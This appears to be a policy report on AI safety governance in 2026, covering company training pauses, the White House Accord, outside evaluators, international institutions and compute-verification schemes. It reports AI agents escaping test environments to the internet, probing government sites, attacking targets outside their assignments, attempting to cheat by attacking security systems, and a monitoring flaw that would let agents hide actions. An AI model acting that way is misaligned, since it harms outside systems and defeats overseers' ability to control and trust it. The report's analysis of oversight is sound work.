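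OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

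In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, which began two days later. It kept the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI therefore also uses separate systems to monitor for misuse.

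OpenAI only partly kept its promise. It delayed Astra and strengthened its controls before confirming the rating, but continued some development in the meantime. It also decided what counted as adequate for a Critical model after seeing the model that had to meet that standard.

Astra also looked safer in OpenAI's own tests than in those run by the British government's AISI. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than Sol did. Both results may be accurate, since the tests covered different situations, but a company that relied only on its own test would have missed the problem.

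### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

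Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. On this view, if careful companies stop, they lose access to the newest models, which they need for safety research, and careless companies set the pace.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, worried that without a fixed point at which Anthropic had to stop, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The exemption for close competition is also very large. A company has the most to lose from pausing when competitors are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

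In November, Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had dropped the pledge and nothing in its public policy required a delay. So a company without a firm pledge may still pause, but it is harder for outsiders to predict when.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table lists the main pauses and a release that OpenAI shelved.

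| Company | What stopped | Timing | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July attack; announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted August 28 | Longer than the two-week pause |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Announced August 31 | Several weeks for the training environments |
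| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported September 28 | No new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Announced in November | At least six weeks |

None of these halted a whole company. During OpenAI's summer pause, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests.

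OpenAI promised to resume training after its September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on October 1 and told the public on October 23.

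OpenAI also began training its most advanced models without access to the open internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced this change, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

Only OpenAI judged whether the new safeguards were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

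These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without collapsing. It can also keep devoting substantial computing power to monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

But OpenAI's two halts lasted only 25 days altogether. At the recent rate, the best models' time horizons grow by about 15% in that time. Both halts came after agents had escaped. The halts are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, or that, with a competitor about to overtake it, it would stop before anything had gone wrong.

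### A game between two companies

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. InfoCom reports that he argued research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI found a less burdensome way to do it, but the burden of a long pause would be much harder to reduce.

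Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to pause for six months. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars, after subtracting each company's expected losses from a disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 35 each | A gets 0, B gets 45 |
| A continues | A gets 45, B gets 0 | 20 each |

If B continues, A gets 20 by continuing and nothing by pausing. If B pauses, A still does better by continuing, with 45 instead of 35. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 20 each, although they would get 35 each if both paused.

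Now suppose the two companies agree to pause and let inspectors look for secret training. The inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough that the other company resumes and both end up with 20. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 45 − 25q, which is less than the 35 from complying when q is above 0.4. The inspectors could miss more than half of all cheats and cheating would still be worth less than complying. If a company caught cheating also had to pay a $25 billion fine, q would only have to exceed 0.2.

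Slow inspectors are much less useful. If a company that cheats keeps half of its extra profit even after being caught, and there is no fine, q must be above 0.8. The companies would also have to start the pause together, since neither gains by pausing first.

A third company outside the agreement could ruin it. If that company took enough customers to reduce the value of a joint pause to 15 each, A and B would both prefer to continue. Anthropic dropped its pledge for a similar reason, and this is why companies want their competitors to face the same rules.

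### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law lets any company pause on its own. Competitors can also usually warn one another about security flaws and write common safety standards, as long as they don't use their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier legally, because it restricts competition directly.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

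Courts also have reason to suspect companies that agree to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

AI companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing. They would be safer with the president's approval under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, or with a law that required the pause.

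### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord calls for. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

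The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies.

At first the companies had no deadlines either. On December 3, they and the administration agreed on some, which CNA reported:

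| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls on how models behave and what systems they enter |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

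This is much faster than California's schemes for auditors. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The wording on board committees is also weak, since a company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting and could comply without holding one.

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public that it has these controls but does not use them, the FTC or a state could sue it for deception. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

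### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed in September to placing outside evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had proposed, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were an early example of how much such evaluators can learn and how much a company can stop them from publishing.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine selected models, some unreleased, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers. It will also assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff, but will also publish what they find.

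This access covers internal experiments, which most laws do not. The evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Even if their findings are alarming, OpenAI still decides whether to continue a training run.

The evaluators also do not yet serve as the inspectors who would make a joint pause possible. In the two-company game, each company has to learn about the other's cheating in time to respond. A public report several months later would be too late, so evaluators would need permission to alert a government or the other company immediately.

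### Trusts, foundations and boards

Some companies have tried to limit their own leaders' power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect a majority of its board. Their choices include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, appointed in May 2025. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

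Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before changing its safety commitments, so the trustees had a chance to object before the company dropped its pause pledge. They could not veto the change, but they could eventually have replaced directors who supported it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can require new safeguards or stop a release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, declined in November 2025 to say whether it had ever done so. OpenAI did not mention an order from the committee when it announced its summer pauses.

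In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that orders a costly pause could face the same pressure from investors and from employees who own shares.

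The accord's independent committees may be even weaker at companies where one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the voting power at Meta, so he can replace any director who resists him.

### Using existing risk standards

Researchers at the University of Oxford argue that AI companies should build their frameworks on existing risk-management standards. These standards describe how an organisation should identify dangers, estimate how likely and how serious they are, decide how much risk to accept, and check that its precautions work. AI companies would then only have to add what is specific to frontier models, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Auditors and regulators could more easily compare companies that followed the same steps.

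*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly assesses the 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI has already moved some way in this direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and OpenAI lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among its influences. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation.

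A well-run process can still approve something dangerous if the company accepts too much risk. Aircraft designers work to a numerical limit, under which a failure that would destroy the plane should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could disagree about whether Astra's safeguards did.

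AI companies could publish the highest chance of a disaster they are willing to accept, along with their estimate of that chance for each new model. The estimates would be rough, because AI companies don't have the decades of records that aircraft makers use to calculate failure rates. But outsiders could still compare the estimates across companies and see when a company raised its limit.

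## International bodies and agreements to slow development

A careful AI company could publish the highest chance of disaster it would accept, but a competitor abroad could still accept a chance ten times higher. A national regulator could do little about a competitor that did not need to sell in the regulator's country. Governments would have to agree on a common limit and check that everyone kept to it. Several international bodies now work on AI, but none of them can inspect a developer or order it to stop.

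### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but they cannot demand data from companies, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

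China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation." A stronger UN body would therefore lack the support of the United States, where most leading developers are based.

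In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code but does not check them. National testing institutes, including AISI and CAISI, have run joint tests of AI agents through their network, which began in 2024 without China as a member.

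| Body | Tasks it serves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Seeing | Relies on published or volunteered evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Coordinating across borders | Has no power to make rules |
| Network of testing institutes | Testing, setting standards | Depends on each member's access to models |
| G7 code and OECD reports | Seeing, setting standards | Companies describe their own conduct |
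| US–China dialogue | Responding to incidents, coordinating across borders | No published definition of an incident |

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

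*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. As of early December, it was unclear whether that meeting had taken place. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. It would also be hard to verify, because a country under attack can't tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in 2024 that humans would control any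 decision to fire nuclear weapons.

The incident channel could be more useful in the short term. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it. A quick message could keep them from retaliating. But neither government can report an incident it does not know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on which ones to pass on.

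Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the United States and China to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. That focus might leave out the AI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary republished by 华尔街见闻, called for the November talks to define a major risk, set reporting deadlines and decide what happens when a country fails to report.

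Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The exchange could give them a common way to describe dangerous capabilities, which they would need before they could limit those capabilities. Chan nevertheless thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

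### Proposals for new bodies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the international work on AI among four possible institutions. The researchers came from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists know about risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Thin evidence and political pressure |
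| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA | Rapid change, and countries that refuse to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines | People can misuse the same technology |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the models and computing power they need | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may withhold models |

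The UN panel is already close to the expert commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. An agreement to slow development would mainly need their proposed governance organization, but they thought that monitoring compliance between rival powers would be very difficult. They suggested that more countries might accept monitoring in return for access to advanced AI. Their proposed collaborative would then help the governance organization, because countries that left would lose that access.

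*International AI Institutions*, a wider review by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models. Five cover much the same ground as Ho's four institutions, with one extra because the review separates coordinating national policies from enforcing restrictions. The other two are forums where governments reach political agreement and bodies that respond to emergencies. The US–China incident channel is a small example of emergency response, though it has no team that could help contain an escaped agent.

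The review also lists doubts about each model. One critic points out that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, and that scientists disagree more about some AI risks. Others note that climate researchers have plentiful data, while researchers who study digital technologies often need companies' permission to get data. A UN panel without access to unpublished test results could therefore write a careful report that misses the most important evidence.

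Governments might not need a new body for everything. Some international lawyers argue that existing rules, such as human rights law and the responsibility of states for harm they cause, already apply to AI. Others would give existing organisations new duties. According to the review, governments have increasingly preferred these approaches, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. These are quicker to make but easier to abandon, as Biden's reporting requirement for developers was.

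### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one central organisation with many overlapping ones. A central body can prevent forum shopping, in which countries or companies take each dispute to whichever organisation suits them best. It also saves small countries the cost of sending diplomats to many separate meetings. But it can be slow to create and hard to change, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract more members.

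If 20 governments must all approve a rule, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the rule has a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20). With two governments, the chance is 90%. This favours starting with a small group, particularly when a few countries have most of the chips and developers.

Several bodies can do the same work without much harm when they only produce information. If the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report disagree about a danger, readers can compare their reasons. Overlap is more dangerous in enforcement, because a developer could move its chips to the country with the weakest inspectors. This suggests using a single register of chips while keeping many sources of scientific advice.

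### How far the atomic energy comparison holds

People who propose an international agency for AI usually have the IAEA in mind, even though the IAEA got off to a slow start. The comparison fits some parts of the IAEA's work better than others.

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Plutonium and uranium, by weight | Possibly chips and the computing done on them |
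| Who inspects | IAEA staff | No international body |
| What members gain | Help with nuclear power, and some assurance about their neighbours | Possibly chips or access to models |
| What happens after a breach | The agency can report it to the UN Security Council | No agreed procedure |

The IAEA can track the risk of nuclear weapons by measuring plutonium, and it treats roughly eight kilograms as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. No amount of computing can serve as a comparable threshold for AI, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Plutonium is also hard to make, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because they are used to make the dangerous product, and counting them is much less useful once that product exists.

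On the other hand, the AI supply chain is easier to watch than the nuclear one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while each sensitive item on an international nuclear control list has between six and 59.

The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is weakest on who gets inspected. Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agreement would have to begin with the United States and China, so the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer model. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a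 year, although inspections stopped in 2020.

The IAEA's record on breaches is discouraging too. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States and China are among the five countries that can veto action by the council, so either could block a penalty against itself. A large training run may take only 100 days, so if diplomats needed a year to agree on a response, the developer could have finished training the model and copied it many times by then.

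### Chips as a reason to join

Under Belfield's design, each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an International AI Agency would then check whether those national systems worked. The benefit of membership would be access to the most advanced chips, which a Secure Chips Agreement would prevent countries without an approved system from importing.

He would build the agency in steps. National testing institutes would run the first evaluations and develop common methods, and governments would agree on safeguards at summits. The agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. The chip agreement would begin by giving every advanced chip a unique number and registering its owner. Random audits would follow, and later perhaps features built into the chips.

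A random audit can catch a large diversion of chips by checking only a small share of them. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 to another site. An inspector who asks to see 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99^300). If only 100 chips were missing, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The audit can't detect chips that were never registered.

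Auditors could also check remotely what chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with undeclared training might fail to respond in time. The auditor would not need to see any of the company's data.

Access to chips is a strong incentive for countries that can't make their own, but a weaker one for China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a US licence, but Bessent said in November that they had ordered few of them because China is developing its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, better American chips could still be a valuable offer, but less so as Chinese factories improved.

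American policy has also moved away from such an exchange. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Washington could offer to ease these controls in return for inspections, but it may never do so if American officials think China will use the chips to catch up.

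Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually run the largest training projects together with companies. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to large companies or a single country. But China might see the project as a joint effort to defeat it. Belfield would seek agreements with adversaries only at the end of the project, by which time they might have built a rival project.

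He says the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. They also depend on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of chips, so better algorithms or better ways of spreading a training run across many sites would weaken them.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that would stop the development of more dangerous AI until people knew how to proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would check compliance.

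The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, since developers can add dangerous skills at that stage with much less computing. People could keep using today's models.

These limits are strict. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times the limit.

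The treaty would require owners to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small cluster would be a very slow way to break the ban.

That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match a 10^24 FLOP run in about 200 days, and after three years in about 67 days. This is the main reason the draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training across scattered small clusters.

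Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because inspectors can count the machines in a building but can't see a researcher think of a better algorithm at home. The draft agreement would rely on evidence from sources including interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Governments would also have to decide which research to ban. A method that makes models cheaper to run might help both hospitals and someone training a dangerous model in secret.

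Governments could adopt the agreement in stages, for example by counting chips before any limit on training took effect. This would let inspectors test their methods while mistakes would still do little harm. But the delay would also give developers time to train larger models, so there could be more dangerous systems by the time the ban began.

Scher and his colleagues believed their limits would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted them in 2025. They conceded that the political will for the treaty did not exist, and that better AI or new ways of developing it could make the treaty less effective. The second problem has grown because developers have since released much more capable models, and a treaty that lets people keep using existing models would now allow those too.

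### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, sets out a slower path instead of an indefinite ban. Under this plan, the United States and China make a deal to slow AI development, verify that both sides keep it, and make AI research more transparent. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

As a rough calculation, if the deal started at the beginning of 2027, with superintelligence three years away, the countries would have to spread three years of progress over 13. Development would have to run at less than a quarter of its normal speed. At Epoch's estimated growth rates, freezing the size of training runs would stretch the three years to only about seven, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2034.

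To reach 2040, the deal would also have to cut the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of three to about 1.8. The countries could do this by limiting the chips available for experiments or by restricting some research, but a limit on training runs would not be enough.

Transparency could help with this. If developers had to disclose their methods and results to inspectors, a sudden improvement would be harder to hide, and the countries could tighten their limits in response. More safety researchers could also study the most advanced models. But if developers published their methods, a company in a country outside the deal could use them. Sharing the most powerful methods only with inspectors and approved researchers would be safer, though outsiders would then be less able to check the inspectors.

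The ten years would be valuable only if people used them well. Researchers might make progress on alignment, and governments could build agencies that would otherwise open too late. A delay would be harder to maintain if it began after developers had automated most AI research, because a secret project could then use AI systems as researchers and would need to trust far fewer people.

### What verification can detect

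Inspectors have the best chance of finding the largest training runs. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to finish a run in 100 days if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. It assumes each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
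| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

A 41-megawatt site needs a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites and electricity records can reveal, while a 0.4-megawatt site could look like an ordinary office building. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP partly by looking for buildings, but to enforce the draft treaty's limit they would have to know where the chips were.

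Chip records would have to be very accurate. Suppose factories have sold ten million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Inspectors could not ignore a 1% gap, even though some of the missing chips might be broken or lost in a warehouse and a country would need a place to hide the rest.

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what each one is doing. A data centre normally used to answer customers' questions could train a model at night. During reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, so this training can look like ordinary use. Inspectors could ask the operator to record samples of the computation and then repeat them on trusted machines. Companies would worry about exposing their secrets, and engineers would have to show that the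 method worked on thousands of chips at once.

A cheat could also divide a training run among many small sites. One hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked together perfectly, or in about six months if slow connections cut their efficiency to 10%. Each site would be too small to need declaring under the draft treaty. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice someone buying many small clusters or hear about it from one of the people running them.

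Nuclear inspectors have struggled to detect undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared material. The agency later gained wider powers to visit other sites in countries that accepted those powers. In 2002, an opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz. Inspectors under an AI agreement would similarly need to be able to follow up tips from defectors and intelligence agencies, as well as visit declared data centres.

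### The objections

American critics expect China to cheat, and Chinese officials could expect the same of the United States. The Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme shows that the fear is reasonable, although the treaty it broke had no inspections. With inspections, how much a country could gain by cheating depends on how quickly inspectors catch it. Suppose a deal slows everyone to less than a quarter of normal speed, as in the calculation for 2040, but one country secretly continues at full speed. It would gain about nine months of progress on the others if inspectors took a year to catch it, and just over two months if they took three.

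A gain of nine months could erase the lead of six to 12 months that Amodei thinks American companies have, but a gain of two months would not. In practice a secret project would probably gain less, since it would have fewer chips and researchers than an open one. The United States would also take a risk without an agreement, because Chinese companies could then catch up openly.

Concentration of power is a harder objection to answer, because a successful agreement could cause it. Officials could abuse their control of chips, as they could under national laws, and the United States and China could use an agreement to keep other countries permanently behind. An agency that inspects developers but owns no large models would have less power to abuse, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear material without building bombs. Other countries could have seats on the agency's board and a share of the benefits,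 as Ho's access collaborative would provide.

Even with those protections, a government could misuse information from inspections, and a temporary limit could become permanent. But having no agreement also concentrates power, since a few companies already control the most capable models. An agreement with published rules, a fixed term and a right of appeal might leave those companies with less unchecked power than they have now.

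More people would also die during a long delay if advanced AI could have cured diseases sooner. One way to weigh this is to discount later benefits. At 4% a year, the rate Acemoglu and Lensman used, benefits that arrive ten years late are worth about a third less. Someone who thinks superintelligence in 2030 has a 60% chance of going well should then accept a ten-year delay only if it raises that chance above 89%. At 1%, the delay would only have to raise it above 66%.

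This calculation counts the AI benefits that would be lost in a disaster but not the people who might be killed, so it understates the case for delay. It also overstates what people would lose by waiting, because they could keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. Still, an agreement that stopped progress for decades without making AI much safer would be hard to defend.

The lack of political will is the strongest objection for the near future. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump rejects international regulation, although Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both want rules for AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi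 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Political will can change quickly after a frightening event. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they did not sign a missile treaty with intrusive on-site inspections until 1987. If the United States and China took as long to get from an incident channel to inspections, they would not have inspections until 2050.

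Governments could shorten that wait by preparing before they agree on any limit. The United States and its allies could begin registering new AI chips now, since their companies design most of these chips and make the machines needed to manufacture them. Older chips would be harder to trace, but their share would shrink. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a register of only new chips would cover half the stock after one year and three-quarters after two.
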